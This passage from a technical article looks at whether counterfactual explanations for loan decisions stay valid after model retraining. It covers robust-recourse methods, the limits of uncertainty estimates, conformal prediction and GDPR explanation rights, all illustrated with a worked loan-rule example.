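| Income to 44.6, debt to 11.9 | 5.55 | 0.08 | 0 |
| Income to 50 | 10 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Debt to 3.1 | 11.9 | 1.4 | 0.2 |

Under the new rule, the lender refuses her again if she paid off 5 thousand of debt, but approves the loan with some margin if she raised her income to 50 thousand instead. The smallest change that would have been enough under the old rule, at a distance of 4.47, also fails.

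The closest point that both rules approve is an income of 44.6 and a debt of 11.9, which means raising her income by 4.6 and cutting her debt by 3.1. This is also the closest approved point under the new rule. Going 24% further than the old rule required would have protected her, but only in the right direction, which the lender couldn't have known before retraining.

Both rules are transparent, so transparency alone does not protect recourse. But it does help her after the change, because she can read the new rule, see why her debt of 10 is no longer low enough, and work out that at her present income she must reduce it to 5.

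### Eight kinds of model change

Researchers have proposed many methods for finding robust counterfactuals, meaning ones that stay valid when the model changes. They have usually tested each method on the kind of change it was designed for. Kostrzewa and Zięba (2026), in *Robust to Which Model Change?*, compared six of these methods and two ordinary ones on the same changes. They trained five neural networks on each of four tabular datasets, then made 200 altered versions of every network, 25 for each of eight kinds of change. They measured how many predictions on test cases each kind of change reversed:

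| Kind of change | Predictions reversed |
|---|---|
| Retraining on a random resample of the records (bootstrap) | 4.9% |
| A different network size | 4.7% |
| The same training from a new random start | 4.6% |
| Flipping some recorded outcomes | 3.7% |
| Different training settings | 3.1% |
| Adding records | 2.2% |
| Deleting records | 1.9% |
| Small random changes to the weights | 0.95% |

Some robust methods come with a mathematical guarantee, but it usually covers only small changes to the model's weights. APΔS, for example, makes 1,378 copies of a network with randomly altered weights and accepts a counterfactual only if every copy gives it the desired prediction. If fewer than 99.5% of all such altered networks would do so, the counterfactual's chance of passing this test is at most 0.995¹³⁷⁸, or about 0.1%. On breast cancer data, 94% of the method's counterfactuals survived small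 changes to the weights, but only 11% survived retraining from a new random start, and 16% survived a change of network size.

The guarantee never covered retraining, so these failures do not contradict it. The researchers could not simply extend it to retraining. When they set the permitted change in the weights by comparing independently trained networks, APΔS found no counterfactual for any of the cases they tried. Two networks can make nearly the same predictions with very different weights, so a limit wide enough to include both also includes many networks that predict badly.

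Results on the FICO credit data show how much more an applicant has to change for a counterfactual to be more likely to survive a change of model. Survival is the share of initially valid counterfactuals that remain valid, averaged over all eight kinds of model change. The size of the applicant's change is averaged over the features, with the change in each feature divided by that feature's median absolute deviation.

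| Method | How it tries to protect the counterfactual | Survival | Size of change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wachter and colleagues' search | Not at all | 52% | 0.44 |
| Nearest approved case | Not at all | 83% | 0.86 |
| RBR | Allows for shifts in the data | 67% | 0.49 |
| ROAR | Allows for shifts in a linear approximation | 93% | 0.48 |
| APΔS | Tests random changes to the weights | 95% | 0.36 |
| BetaRCE | Tests 32 retrained networks | 98% | 0.92 |
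| RNCE | Covers every small change to the weights | 99% | 0.95 |
| RobX | Requires steady predictions nearby | 100% | 0.96 |
| RobX, strict setting | The same, with a higher threshold | 100% | 1.37 |

Counterfactuals from Wachter and colleagues' search had little better than an even chance of still working after the model changed. Those from the strict version of RobX almost always still worked, but they required changes about three times as large. On all four datasets, the strict version was the most robust method and required the largest changes. The ordinary version was nearly as robust with smaller changes, so the strict version added very little robustness.

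A large change does not guarantee that a counterfactual will survive. The nearest approved case was almost as far away as BetaRCE's counterfactuals but failed much more often. APΔS did well on the credit data with the smallest changes, although it had done badly on the cancer data. Survival rates also leave out counterfactuals that were never valid. On the wine quality data, 93% of ROAR's valid counterfactuals survived, but only 73% of those it produced were valid.

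Kostrzewa and Zięba tested no transparent models, because two of the methods require neural networks. They retrained the models only on records from the original dataset, so the survival rates don't account for a recession or a change in who applies for loans.

### Whether linear models are steadier

Counterfactuals can survive retraining less often with a linear model than with a neural network, even though a linear model has few weights for new data to move. In *A Probabilistic Consensus-Driven Approach for Robust Counterfactual Explanations*, Kostrzewa, Zieba and Stefanowski (2026) retrained logistic regression models and neural networks 30 times each on the original records plus some new ones, and 30 times each on new records alone. For two methods with little or no protection against model changes, counterfactuals on the diabetes and credit data survived 65% to 92% of the time with a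 neural network, but only 37% to 43% with logistic regression.

If retraining moved the boundary equally often in both directions, a counterfactual right on the boundary should survive about half the time. Survival below 50% suggests that the retrained regressions shifted systematically against these counterfactuals. At its mildest setting, the researchers' own robust method also required larger changes for logistic regression than for a network, about three times as large on the diabetes data and about one and a half times as large on the credit data.

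Christodoulou and Sun studied how far a counterfactual moves when the data become noisier. They added random errors to the features, flipped some of the outcomes, retrained the models and searched again for the same people, generating about 100,000 counterfactuals in total. Their measure is 0 if the new counterfactual is identical to the one found with the least noise, and 1 if it has moved by as much as the total size of the original's feature values. These are the median results at high noise for artificial data with two features:

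| Model | Exact search | NICE | DiCE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.18 | 0.31 | 1.05 |
| Neural network | not used | 0.55 | 1.06 |
| Random forest | not used | 0.63 | 1.25 |

Logistic regression was the most stable model here with either NICE or an exact search, but the search method mattered more than the model. Even at low noise, DiCE's counterfactuals for logistic regression moved by 0.82, while those from the exact search did not move. The researchers had to run DiCE with a random search, which probably explains much of its instability.

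No combination of model and search method gave the steadiest counterfactuals in every case. On Give Me Some Credit, which has only numerical features, Bayesian logistic regression gave the steadiest counterfactuals on average. The random forest was about as accurate as logistic regression, but its counterfactuals moved further at the highest noise levels. By contrast, on the German credit and census data, which include many categorical features such as occupation, exact counterfactuals for logistic regression were very unstable, and those from DiCE and NICE were steadier. Neural networks did best on the artificial dataset with the most features.

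The loan rule may illustrate one reason why exact counterfactuals can change abruptly. With changes scaled by median absolute deviation (10 for income and 8 for debt), the nearest counterfactual under the old rule was to cut debt by 5, a distance of 0.625. Under the new rule, debt would have to fall by 10, a distance of 1.25, while raising income by 6.7 is a distance of only 0.67. Because this distance measure favours changing one feature, a moderate change in the weights can replace advice about debt with advice about income. With many categories, there are more features for the advice to switch between.

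Christodoulou and Sun give an example from the census data, using DiCE and logistic regression. As the noise increased, the counterfactual for a 28-year-old man changed his age to 25, then 25 again, then 61, then 19. The investment income he supposedly needed rose from about $41,000 to $82,000. The model's accuracy fell by less than ten percentage points over the same range of noise.

An old counterfactual can still work after the model changes, even if the nearest one has moved. When the lender retrained, the nearest approved point for our applicant moved, but an income of 50 was enough for approval both before and after. The study therefore shows how consistent a lender's explanations will look, but not how often old ones will stop working.

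### Protection from epistemic uncertainty

A lender doesn't know what its next model will be, but it can estimate its epistemic uncertainty about the current one. Researchers use such estimates in three main ways to find counterfactuals that should stay valid when the model changes.

**Bayesian guarantees.** Duell and Fan (2026), in *Provably Robust Bayesian Counterfactual Explanations Under Model Changes*, use Bayesian models to find counterfactuals whose average probability of the desired outcome is at least 1 − δ and varies little from one plausible set of weights to another. They prove that after an update the probability is still at least

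(1 − δ) − 2 × √(KL / 2)

The Kullback–Leibler divergence (KL) measures how far the new distribution of weights is from the old one. If the counterfactual starts at 95%, it is certain to stay above 50% as long as KL is no more than about 0.10. The proof therefore applies only to small updates, and the lender doesn't know KL until it has retrained.

The Bayesian version of the loan rule shows how small the update has to be. There, the weight of income was uncertain by a standard deviation of 0.01 and the weight of debt by 0.02. If only one weight moves and the uncertainties stay the same, KL is half the square of the movement in standard deviations. A limit of 0.10 then allows a movement of 0.45 standard deviations. In our retrained rule, both weights moved by five standard deviations, which makes KL equal to 25 and the guaranteed probability negative, so the guarantee says nothing. (The factor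 of 2 in the formula is unnecessary, since a probability can't change by more than √(KL / 2), but removing it only raises the limit to 0.9 standard deviations.)

The earlier advice based on this model also fails. An income of 42.5 and a debt of 10 had a 96% chance of approval under the right weights, but the retrained rule gives that point a score of −0.125. The 96% accounted for the limited number of past records but not for a change in how borrowers behave, which is the most likely reason for such a large shift in the weights.

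Duell and Fan tested their bound by adding 1% of the training data at a time and adjusting only the network's last layer, at a very low learning rate. The bound held in all five updates they list for the cancer data, where KL stayed below 0.0005. These updates were at least 200 times smaller than the limit, so the test doesn't resemble the yearly retraining of a loan model.

**Density.** Another approach keeps counterfactuals where records are plentiful, assuming that good models agree there. *Density-Guided Robust Counterfactual Explanations on Tabular Data under Model Multiplicity* (Tan, Guo and colleagues, 2026) trains a classifier on the real classes plus one extra class of random noise. The classifier's score for "approved" minus its score for "noise" equals the logarithm of how common similar records are among approved cases, plus a constant. The search for counterfactuals keeps this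 difference high.

The counterfactuals were tested on seven very different classifiers, including nearest neighbours, boosted trees and neural networks. On the census data, the classifiers gave the desired outcome 90% of the time, compared with 75% for the best competing method. On the FICO credit data, the figure was 76%, about the same as BetaRCE's 77%. Removing the density term lowered the results on all four real datasets by 4 to 17 percentage points.

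The researchers also compared density with the classifiers' disagreement, which they measured with the same entropy formula as for ensembles. Disagreement clearly rose as records became rarer in the census data, but the pattern was less regular in the credit data. Models can disagree even where records are plentiful if the classes overlap. On the reoffending data, where the classifiers were only 68% accurate on average, more than a quarter of their predictions still went against the counterfactual. Tan and colleagues add that some legitimate cases are rare and that historical data may contain few people from some groups. A lender using this method might steer an applicant from such a group towards a profile typical of other groups.

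**Consensus.** The lender can also train many models and look for a point that most of them approve. BetaRCE uses 32 models and accepts a counterfactual only if there is a 95% chance that at least 90% of such models would approve it. If we treat every survival rate as equally likely at the start, as we did for the tree's leaves, all 32 have to approve it. If they do, the lower limit on the survival rate is 0.05^(1/33), or 91%. If one model rejects it, the limit falls below 90% and the search must continue.

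Kostrzewa and colleagues average the predictions of 40 models and train a generative model to learn which records are common at each level of that average. The user sets a minimum level. On the credit data with a neural network, raising the minimum from 0.7 to 0.9 increased the share of counterfactuals that survived the harder of their two tests from 93% to 98%, but made the required changes about 50% larger. They describe the level as the share of models that must agree, which is not quite right, because models can have the same average whether or not they agree.

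The consensus approach assumes that the next model will resemble those in the ensemble, and Kostrzewa and colleagues warn that their method may fail if the next model differs. In the loan example, rules trained on resamples of the old records would be close to the old rule. They could all approve an applicant with an income of 42.5 and a debt of 10, but the retrained rule would still refuse that applicant.

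### When several good models exist already

Even a lender that never retrains could have deployed any model in its Rashomon set, and it might switch to another for reasons unrelated to the applicant.

Jabbari (2026), in *Optimizing Recourse Under Predictive Multiplicity*, measures what it costs to satisfy several models at once. The method starts with equal weights on all the models and repeats these steps:

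1. Find the change within the applicant's budget that gives the lowest weighted penalty, where a model's penalty is high if it gives a low probability of approval.
2. Increase the weights of the models whose penalties are still high.

This pushes the search towards a change that produces the desired outcome even under the least favourable model. The models can be of different kinds, since the method compares their predictions, not their parameters.

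On the German credit data, Jabbari used 24 logistic regressions and limited the total change to 2, with each feature measured in standard deviations. Within this limit, recourse was possible under a single model in 92.5% of cases on average. It was possible under every model, though not necessarily through the same change, for 64.4% of applicants. One change satisfied all 24 models for 57.2%. Most of the drop from 92.5% therefore came from applicants who had no recourse within the limit under at least one model. With a limit of 5, the method found a common change for 99.7%.

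Short decision trees did not solve the problem. With five trees of depth four on the COMPAS data, the method found a change that worked in all five for 62.5% of people at a budget of 2, and for 78.5% at a budget of 10. Each tree is easy to read, but a defendant who read only one wouldn't learn what the other four require.

Satisfying a list of known models is also different from satisfying every good model. *ElliCE* (2026) aims at the second goal. For a linear model trained with a squared-error penalty, the Rashomon set is an ellipsoid around the best weights, and the lowest score that any model in it gives to a case x is

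score of the best model − √(ε × xᵀA⁻¹x)

Here ε is the margin of error that defines the set, and A is a matrix built from the training records. The subtracted term is large when x is unlike those records. The method looks for the closest point at which even this lowest score passes the threshold, so epistemic uncertainty determines how much the applicant has to change. For other models the ellipsoid is an approximation, and for neural networks it covers only the last layer.

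Jabbari compared the two methods on 50 good models that neither had used in its search. On Give Me Some Credit, every change found by Jabbari's method satisfied the 24 known models, but none satisfied all the new ones, while *ElliCE* succeeded 99% of the time. On German credit with a budget of 5, Jabbari's method succeeded for 99% of applicants and *ElliCE* for only 27%, because satisfying the whole ellipsoid often required more than the budget allowed.

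These budgets also affect groups differently. On Give Me Some Credit, the success rates of people under 40 and people of 40 or over differed by 37 percentage points at the smaller budget and by 20 points at twice that budget. On COMPAS, doubling the budget widened the gap between women and men from 7 to 16.5 points. The estimates are imprecise, but they give a lender reason to check who can make the changes its more robust advice requires.

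### Honouring a counterfactual once given

All these methods require the applicant to do more now in case the model changes later. The lender could instead promise that the advice will hold. For example, it could state in its letter that, whatever its new model predicts, it will approve her if she reapplies within a year with a debt of 10 or less, an income of at least 40 and no new missed payments.

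The promise moves the cost of retraining from the applicant to the lender. Under the new rule, our applicant with a debt of 10 has a 38% chance of repaying. If the lender breaks even at a 50% chance of repayment, a default costs it as much as a repaid loan earns. Honouring the promise then loses the lender, on average, 0.62 − 0.38 = 0.24 of the profit on one repaid loan. The lender chose when to retrain and can spread such losses over many customers, while the applicant could not foresee the change or insure against it.

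Judging by the survival rates, the lender would have to overrule its new model for almost half the applicants who followed advice from Wachter and colleagues' search on the credit data. With BetaRCE it would do so for about 2%, but applicants would have to make changes about twice as large. A lender bound by its promises would have good reason to use a robust method, but might be tempted to ask for far larger changes than necessary. A regulator who required such promises would therefore also have to monitor the size of the changes.

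A promise can harm the applicant too. If the new model is right, she is more likely to default than to repay, and a default would leave her worse off than a refusal. The lender might set a short time limit on the promise, or offer a smaller loan when the new model predicts a very high probability of default. It should also tell her what has changed, so she can decide whether she still wants the loan.

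Kostrzewa and colleagues mention a related method, by Ferrario and Loi, that trains the next model partly on counterfactuals the lender has already issued. They object that it alters the training procedure and cannot work when somebody else manages the model. These counterfactuals also describe people who may not exist, with outcomes nobody has observed. If there are enough of them to move the decision boundary, they may make the model worse for everyone else.

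A simpler option is for the lender to keep the old model and run it again when the applicant returns. This works for a neural network as well as for the loan rule, and it covers every change that would have led to approval under the old model, not just the one in the letter. If the rule is published, the applicant can also check for herself that the lender has kept its promise.

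## Whether the uncertainty estimates can be trusted

Under the loan rule, a man with an income of 400 and no debt scores 40 − 0 − 2 = 38. That puts his chance of default at about 3 in 10¹⁷, although the lender may never have had a customer like him. The rule alone doesn't show this because, as *Ensemble-based Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) points out, a single model outputs probabilities as if they were exact.

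The Bayesian version of the rule, which uses a range of plausible weights, warns the lender about the man with an income of 400 and a debt of 195, whose score has a standard deviation of 5.1. The same formula gives a standard deviation of 3.6 for the man with no debt, but his score is more than ten standard deviations above the boundary, so the rule approves him under practically every plausible set of weights. The lender knows equally little about both men but gets a warning only about the one near the boundary.

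### The same records under two kinds of rule

Both versions of the rule assume that the score changes in a straight line with income. Suppose the lender lets the line bend:

s = −1 + 0.1 × (income − 40) − 0.2 × (debt − 15) + c × (income − 40)²

Suppose also that the estimate of c from the records is 0, with a standard deviation of 0.0005, and that its error is independent of the others. This changes the uncertainty around the best-fitting rule but not the rule itself. In this table, "approval" means the chance that the applicant would be approved under the right weights.

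| Income | Debt | Score | Standard deviation, straight | Approval, straight | Standard deviation, bending | Approval, bending |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 15 | −1 | 0.1 | 0% | 0.1 | 0% |
| 50 | 15 | 0 | 0.14 | 50% | 0.15 | 50% |
| 400 | 195 | −1 | 5.1 | 42% | 65 | 49% |
| 400 | 0 | 38 | 3.6 | 100% | 65 | 72% |

At ordinary incomes, where the lender has records, the bend makes almost no difference. But at an income of 400, the rule multiplies c by 360², or about 130,000, so even a small uncertainty about c makes the score very uncertain. By the entropy formula, the epistemic uncertainty about the man with no debt is almost 0 bits with straight lines and 0.83 bits with lines that can bend.

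Sokol and colleagues generalize this point, arguing that the more restrictive the model class, the lower the uncertainty. Neural networks are at the other extreme because they can approximate almost any function. A lender may therefore find less epistemic uncertainty in its loan rule than in an ensemble of networks trained on the same records. The rule's extra certainty comes from assuming a straight line, though the lender may conclude that the rule is better informed. That certainty is justified only as far as the lender has good reason to believe the assumption holds at an income of 400.

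### When the model class is wrong

Kato, Tax and Loog (2022), in *A view on model misspecification in uncertainty quantification*, call a model misspecified if its class does not contain the truth, and they say every model is misspecified to some degree. They argue that we can trust an estimate of epistemic uncertainty only if the class contains the truth or the estimate allows for misspecification. An ensemble doesn't help, because its members usually come from the same class and can all be wrong in the same way. *DEUP* (2021) makes the same criticism of any estimate based on disagreement between models.

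In the earlier example, salaried workers repay monthly loans and default on loans due after the harvest, and seasonal workers do the reverse. Suppose the lender fits a logistic rule with one weight for the job and one for the repayment schedule. Both weights come out at 0, and everyone gets a repayment probability of 0.5. With thousands of records the lender can be very sure of those weights, so the entropy formula gives an epistemic uncertainty near 0 and an aleatoric uncertainty of 1 bit. But the two features together determine every outcome, so the true aleatoric uncertainty is 0. The formula counts all of the model class's error as chance, and more records of the same kind would only make the lender more confident in this wrong result.

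Flexible models can make a milder form of this mistake. Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2025), in *Position: Epistemic uncertainty estimation methods are fundamentally incomplete*, blame regularisation, the pressure towards simple functions that training needs when data are limited. It biases predictions even if the class contains the truth. When a network learns to predict a number and the noise around it, the bias ends up in the noise:

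estimated noise variance = true noise variance + (predicted mean − true mean)²

If the true variance is 1 and the prediction is off by 2, the network learns a variance of 5.

They tested this on artificial data with one feature. At low values of the feature, the outcome follows a rapidly changing curve with almost no noise. At high values, the curve is simple and the noise is large. An ensemble of ten networks failed to learn the rapidly changing part. Its predictions there were clearly wrong, but its epistemic uncertainty stayed low and it overestimated the noise.

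Jiménez and colleagues also found that ensembles miss part of the variation they are supposed to measure. The members of an ordinary ensemble learn from one dataset and differ only in their random starts. The researchers drew 20 separate datasets and trained ten networks on each. The predictions of these networks varied more than those of the ordinary ensemble, because they also reflected differences between the datasets. The other methods tested also gave estimates that were too low. The researchers advise treating an estimate of epistemic uncertainty as a lower bound and checking for bias separately, for example on held-back data.

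A larger model class is less likely to leave out the true model, but it also contains more candidates that fit the data equally well. Kato and colleagues therefore expect some intermediate size to be best, though they say it is unclear whether anyone can measure the two sides of this trade-off in practice.

### What a visible assumption is worth

A supporter of transparent models can reply that at least everyone can see the straight line. A critic who reads the loan rule knows at once that it will give near-certain predictions for anyone with a very high income and no debt, and can ask for a correction.

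Sokol and colleagues discuss one correction, a background class, which is an extra outcome for inputs unlike the training data. A made-up version counts the past customers whose income and debt are both within 10 thousand of the applicant's. If there are n, the lender gives a probability of n/(n + 5) to the ordinary outcomes and the rest to "unfamiliar". With 900 similar customers, the unfamiliar share is 0.6%, and the ordinary prediction hardly changes. With four, it is 56%, and for the man with an income of 400, who has none, it is 100%. People can read this addition as easily as the rule, although somebody had to choose the 10 thousand and the 5.

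Sokol and colleagues have reservations about such repairs because the corrected predictions no longer follow from the original model's assumptions. They suggest that a lender who needs a repair should consider a different model class instead.

A background class also doesn't correct the estimates for salaried and seasonal workers, since the lender has plenty of records of both. An analyst has to find that error by comparing predictions with outcomes group by group, which would show that the rule gives salaried workers with monthly loans a 50% chance of repaying, while all of them repay. She can make the same comparison for a black box, but if she can read the rule, she can see that it has no term combining job and schedule, so she knows which groups to check first.

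### Criticism of the entropy formula

Even with the right model class, the standard formula can give odd results. In an empty leaf of a decision tree, the lender has no records and treats every repayment rate from 0 to 1 as equally likely. This is complete ignorance about the repayment rate, yet Wimmer and colleagues calculate a total uncertainty of 1 bit, of which 0.72 is aleatoric and only 0.28 epistemic. The formula gives the same figures for an ensemble of two models that predict repayment probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2. If the lender sent cases to a loan officer only when epistemic uncertainty exceeded 0.3 bits, it would never send one from an empty leaf.

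The epistemic part reaches its maximum of 1 bit when the lender has narrowed the possibilities to two, certain repayment and certain default. Wimmer and colleagues conclude that the formula measures conflict between hypotheses more than ignorance. The epistemic part also depends on where the range of possible repayment rates lies. A range from 0.3 to 0.7 gives 0.04 bits, while an equally wide range from 0.45 to 0.85 gives 0.08.

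They also doubt that epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty should add up to the total. Before a lender has any data, total and epistemic uncertainty should both be at their maximum. If both range from 0 to 1 bit, subtracting one from the other gives an aleatoric uncertainty of 0, however random repayment really is. The difference is therefore at best a lower limit on the true randomness.

As the researchers added training images, estimated aleatoric uncertainty fell in three of four cases, although more data should not reduce the randomness it measures. On tabular data, the researchers moved four classes closer together until the classes overlapped heavily. The aleatoric estimate rose, as it should, and the epistemic estimate stayed very low even when accuracy collapsed.

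Researchers disagree on how to define epistemic uncertainty, and so on what a correct estimate would be. *Position: Uncertainty Quantification Needs Reassessment for Large-language Model Agents* (Kirchhof et al., 2025) considers a case where only two models remain plausible and they contradict each other. Epistemic uncertainty is then at its maximum if it means disagreement between the models, but close to zero if it depends on how many models remain plausible.

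In *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*, Bickford Smith and colleagues (2024) argue that researchers use two terms for too many different quantities, including a model's uncertainty, the amount by which more data would reduce it, the model's accuracy and the spread of real outcomes. The epistemic part of the formula only estimates how far uncertainty would fall with unlimited data, and the estimate can be poor. In the empty leaf, it is 0.28 bits. Unlimited data would remove the full 1 bit if everyone there would repay, and nothing if exactly half would. The estimate is an average over all the possible repayment rates, so it may be far from the reduction at the true rate.

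They propose starting from the decision and measuring uncertainty as the expected loss from the best available action. An applicant with a 0.2 chance of repaying and one with a 0.8 chance have the same entropy, 0.72 bits. With the earlier costs of $5,000 for a default and $500 for a lost customer, the lender's best action is to refuse both, at an expected loss of $100 for the first and $400 for the second. By this measure, the second case is four times as uncertain, and finding out more about that applicant could also save the lender more.

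Despite these criticisms, the epistemic estimate is useful for at least one task, choosing which new cases to label. In experiments by Bickford Smith and colleagues, it did this better than total uncertainty, even though it was a worse estimate of the long-run reduction in uncertainty. They suggest that it tracks what a model would learn from the next case more closely than what the model would learn eventually. A lender can therefore use it with more confidence when deciding which records to collect than when deciding whether to trust a prediction.

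### Whether the two kinds separate in practice

Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh (*Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement*, 2024) tested 19 methods on 13 tasks, using two standard photograph collections, ImageNet and CIFAR-10. They applied the entropy formula to the 12 methods that produce a range of predictions for each image, and checked whether the aleatoric and epistemic estimates rank the images differently.

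The two uncertainty estimates hardly differed in how they ranked images. On ImageNet, their rank correlation was between 0.78 and 0.99 for every method, where 1 would mean identical rankings. On CIFAR-10, it was at least 0.93 for 11 of the 12 methods. Some correlation is unavoidable, because ambiguous images are also rarer in ImageNet's training data, but the researchers estimated that this accounts for a correlation of no more than 0.45.

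They also compared the estimates with outside evidence. For aleatoric uncertainty, they used disagreement among the people who had labelled each image. Almost all the methods' estimates had a rank correlation of between 0.37 and 0.46 with that disagreement. For epistemic uncertainty, they tested whether each method gave higher values to artificially corrupted images than to clean ones. The Mahalanobis method, which measures how far an image is from the training data in the network's internal values, did best. But it had been tuned on corruptions of the same severity, which gave it an unfair advantage, and it lost its lead when the researchers made the corruptions more severe.

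The Mahalanobis estimates were unrelated to human disagreement, which makes them well suited to pairing with an estimate of aleatoric uncertainty. Their correlation with the uncertainty of an ordinary network was only 0.15. Mucsányi and colleagues consider such pairs of specialised estimates more promising than splitting a single estimate of total uncertainty into two parts.

The benchmark covers only images, and loan records may behave differently. But a similar correlation in tabular data would explain why, in Sokol and colleagues' experiments, searches using an ordinary ensemble found much the same counterfactuals whichever kind of uncertainty they tried to reduce. If the two estimates rise and fall together, a search that lowers one also lowers the other.

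### Ensembles and their alternatives

A lender can get its estimates from several kinds of method. This comparison draws mainly on Jiménez and colleagues:

| Method | How it works | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Ensemble | Trains several models from different random starts | Misses the variation that other data would cause |
| Bootstrap ensemble | Trains each model on a resample of the records | Captures some of that variation, but still gives low estimates |
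| Bayesian approximation | Estimates a range of plausible weights | Often explores only one group of good models, and depends on prior assumptions |
| Evidential method | Trains one network to output a range of probabilities | The size of the estimate depends on a training setting |
| Distance method | Measures how far a case is from the training data | Takes no account of bias |
| Error prediction | Trains a second model to predict the first one's errors | Allows for bias, but adds another model to maintain |

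No method was best at everything. In the image benchmark, evidential methods were the best at predicting which answers would be wrong. But their networks were less accurate, so they lost this advantage when the task was to answer the easy cases and abstain on the rest.

Conformal prediction avoids many of these problems by promising less. Suppose a lender wants sets of possible outcomes that contain the true one 90% of the time, and holds back 99 past loans:

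1. For each held-back loan, subtract from 1 the probability that the model gave to what actually happened.
2. Sort these 99 scores and take the 90th smallest. Suppose it is 0.7.
3. For a new applicant, include every outcome with a probability of at least 1 − 0.7 = 0.3.

The applicant with a 0.27 chance of repaying gets a set containing only default, while an applicant with a 0.5 chance gets a set containing both outcomes. If new applicants come from the same population as the held-back ones, the sets will contain the true outcome at least 90% of the time on average. This holds for any model, even a misspecified one, and for any number of records. A bad model produces more sets that contain both outcomes.

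The guarantee holds only on average across applicants. Suppose 20 of 1,000 applicants are unlike any past customer. The lender's sets could be wrong for all 20 and still meet the 90% target, as long as no more than 80 of the other 980 are wrong. The man with an income of 400 and no debt gets a set containing only repayment, with no warning that it may be wrong. The sets also don't separate the two kinds of uncertainty, since a set containing both outcomes may reflect overlapping classes or a lack of records. Jiménez and colleagues regard conformal prediction as a complement to estimates of epistemic uncertainty, not a replacement.

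The 90% guarantee covers applicants drawn from the population, so it does not extend to counterfactuals, which a search picks because the model approves them. This is true even when a method such as ECCCo uses conformal sets to guide the search.

### Variation that comes from the explainer

Two explanations of the same decision can differ even when the model is fixed. *Quantifying and Mitigating Epistemic Uncertainty in Local Rule-Based Explanations* (Bobek and Mozolewski, 2026) studies explainers that describe a model's behaviour around one case with a short rule. The rule depends on which neighbouring cases the explainer uses, and many choices are reasonable.

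Suppose such an explainer describes two decisions under the loan rule. A woman with an income of 50 and a debt of 5 reads that the lender approves people with debts under 10. A man with an income of 35 and a debt of 12 reads that it refuses people with incomes under 45. Each statement fits the person who received it. But someone with an income of 42 and a debt of 8 meets both conditions, so the two statements predict opposite decisions for that person.

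Bobek and Mozolewski measure how often rules from neighbouring cases contradict each other in this way. To reduce these contradictions, they look at the cases that both rules cover, find the single question that best separates the conflicting predictions, and add it to the rule that is too general. Across 1,350 configurations on standard tabular datasets, this reduced their measure of contradiction by only 10.58% on average.

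They call this variation epistemic uncertainty, but the uncertainty is about how to describe the model, so more loan records would not remove it. Sokol and colleagues object to this mixing of terms because, when an explainer gives a different answer each time, it is hard to tell how much of the variation comes from the model.

A lender can separate the two sources. It can run the explainer several times on one fixed model, so that any differences come from the explainer. It can then retrain the model and use an explainer that always gives the same answer for the same model, such as an exact search for the loan rule, so that any differences come from the model. In Christodoulou and Sun's tests, an auditor who saw only DiCE's shifting counterfactuals might have blamed the logistic regression for instability that probably came largely from DiCE's random search.

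### What a wrong estimate does to a counterfactual

A search that relies on uncertainty estimates will go wherever those estimates are low. Suppose the lender looks for the income that would make approval safest for the applicant with a debt of 15, measuring safety by how many standard deviations her score is above 0. With straight-line rules, approval becomes safer the more she earns, without limit. With rules that can bend, approval is safest at an income of about 67 and less safe above that, because the lender has few records of higher earners. Both kinds of rules are based on the same records, but the straight-line rules direct her toward incomes for which the lender has little evidence.

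For models that underestimate epistemic uncertainty, Sokol and colleagues suggest judging a counterfactual by the highest uncertainty near it instead of the average. This partial safeguard helps if the estimate is low in some places and high in others. It can't help with the man who has an income of 400 and no debt, because the straight-line estimates are practically zero all around him. Counting the past customers near a counterfactual is cruder, but the count does not depend on the shape of the rule.

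If the uncertainty estimates are too high, the search rules out changes that would reliably lead to approval, and the applicant is told to make a larger change than she needs to.

Confusing the two kinds of uncertainty can also lead the lender to give the wrong explanation. Zhu and colleagues withhold ordinary explanations when epistemic uncertainty is high and offer counterfactuals when only aleatoric uncertainty is high. If the estimates are as closely correlated as in the image benchmark, few applicants will have high aleatoric uncertainty alone, so many borderline applicants who should receive a counterfactual would instead be told that the model lacks data on people like them.

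The most misleading result comes from a misspecified model with plenty of data. Suppose the lender in the example of salaried and seasonal workers requires a repayment probability of at least 0.6. Its rule gives everyone 0.5, so it refuses them all. A salaried worker who applied for a loan due after the harvest asks what she could change, and the lender correctly reports that under its rule no other job or repayment schedule would have helped. She would in fact have repaid a monthly loan, but the uncertainty estimates indicate that her case is a matter of chance and that more records would not help.

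## What the law asks for and what people can use

Lenders in the European Union and the United States have to explain many of their refusals, whether or not anyone can interpret their models. The laws differ in which decisions they cover and how much the lender must tell the applicant.

### Counterfactuals under the GDPR

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is the EU's main privacy law. Article 22 restricts fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects, such as refusing an online credit application. If a company relies on a contract or on the person's consent to make such a decision, the person can ask for human intervention, give their point of view and contest the result. Article 15 lets them request "meaningful information about the logic involved". Recital 71, part of the regulation's introductory text, also mentions a right to an explanation of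 the decision, but recitals are not binding.

Wachter and colleagues concluded in 2017 that the GDPR contained no binding right to an explanation of an individual decision. Article 15's wording on automated decisions also appears in the articles on privacy notices, which companies must issue before they make any decision. Guidance from Europe's data protection authorities treated all these articles alike. On this reading, a lender could comply by telling customers in general terms what kinds of data it uses and why that data is relevant.

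A counterfactual about one person's loan would therefore go beyond what the law required. Wachter and colleagues also thought its simple "if-then" form suited the GDPR's demand for concise and intelligible information. A counterfactual reveals nothing about other customers and little about the model, so it is less likely to infringe their privacy or expose the lender's trade secrets.

A counterfactual may be less useful for contesting a decision, depending on who decides the second time. Wachter and colleagues describe four possibilities:

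1. A person decides afresh and ignores the model.
2. A person decides, taking the model's assessment into account.
3. A person checks the data and the process, and the model decides again.
4. The model decides again without human involvement.

In the first case, an explanation of the old decision has no practical effect on the new one. In the others, it may help the applicant point out a wrong entry or a bad inference. But in the first two cases the new decision is no longer fully automated, so Article 22 no longer protects her if she wants to contest it again.

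### The *Dun & Bradstreet* judgment

An Austrian mobile phone company refused a woman a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had found her uncreditworthy. The agency told her only that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting", and the score it sent her suggested very good credit. It claimed a trade secret protected everything else. An Austrian court ruled in 2019 that this was not enough, but the agency provided nothing more, and the woman had to go to another court to enforce the ruling. That court's expert thought she should receive her data, the mathematical formula, her value for each factor and the ranges within which different data get the same value.

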